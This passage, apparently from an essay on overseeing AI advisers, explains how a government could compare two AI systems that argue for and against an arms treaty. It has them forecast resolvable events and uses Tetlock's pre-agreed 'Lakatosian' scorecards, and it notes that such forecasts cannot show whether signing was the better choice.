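For a decision such as the arms treaty, the overseer can build a set of smaller questions. Tetlock proposed clustering questions this way in a class published by Edge (2015), so that forecasting tournaments could address large issues. An AI system that recommends signing the treaty might forecast whether inspectors will get into the rival's bases within a year, whether the rival will test the new missile, and whether its defense budget will fall. A second system that opposes the treaty would forecast the same events. Each question resolves within a year or two, though the larger argument may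 never be settled.

The two sides should agree beforehand on what each result would mean, because Tetlock's experts changed their minds far too little when they could interpret the results themselves. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on bets negotiated in advance, and keep scorecards that give them a reason to honor those bets. It calls the scorecards "Lakatosian" after the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described how scientists protect a favorite theory by adjusting the assumptions around it.

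If the system that favored the treaty forecasts the inspections, the missile test and the budget much better than its rival, the government has good reason to think that system understands the other state. The government still can't be sure that signing was the better choice, because all of those forecasts concern a world in which it signed.
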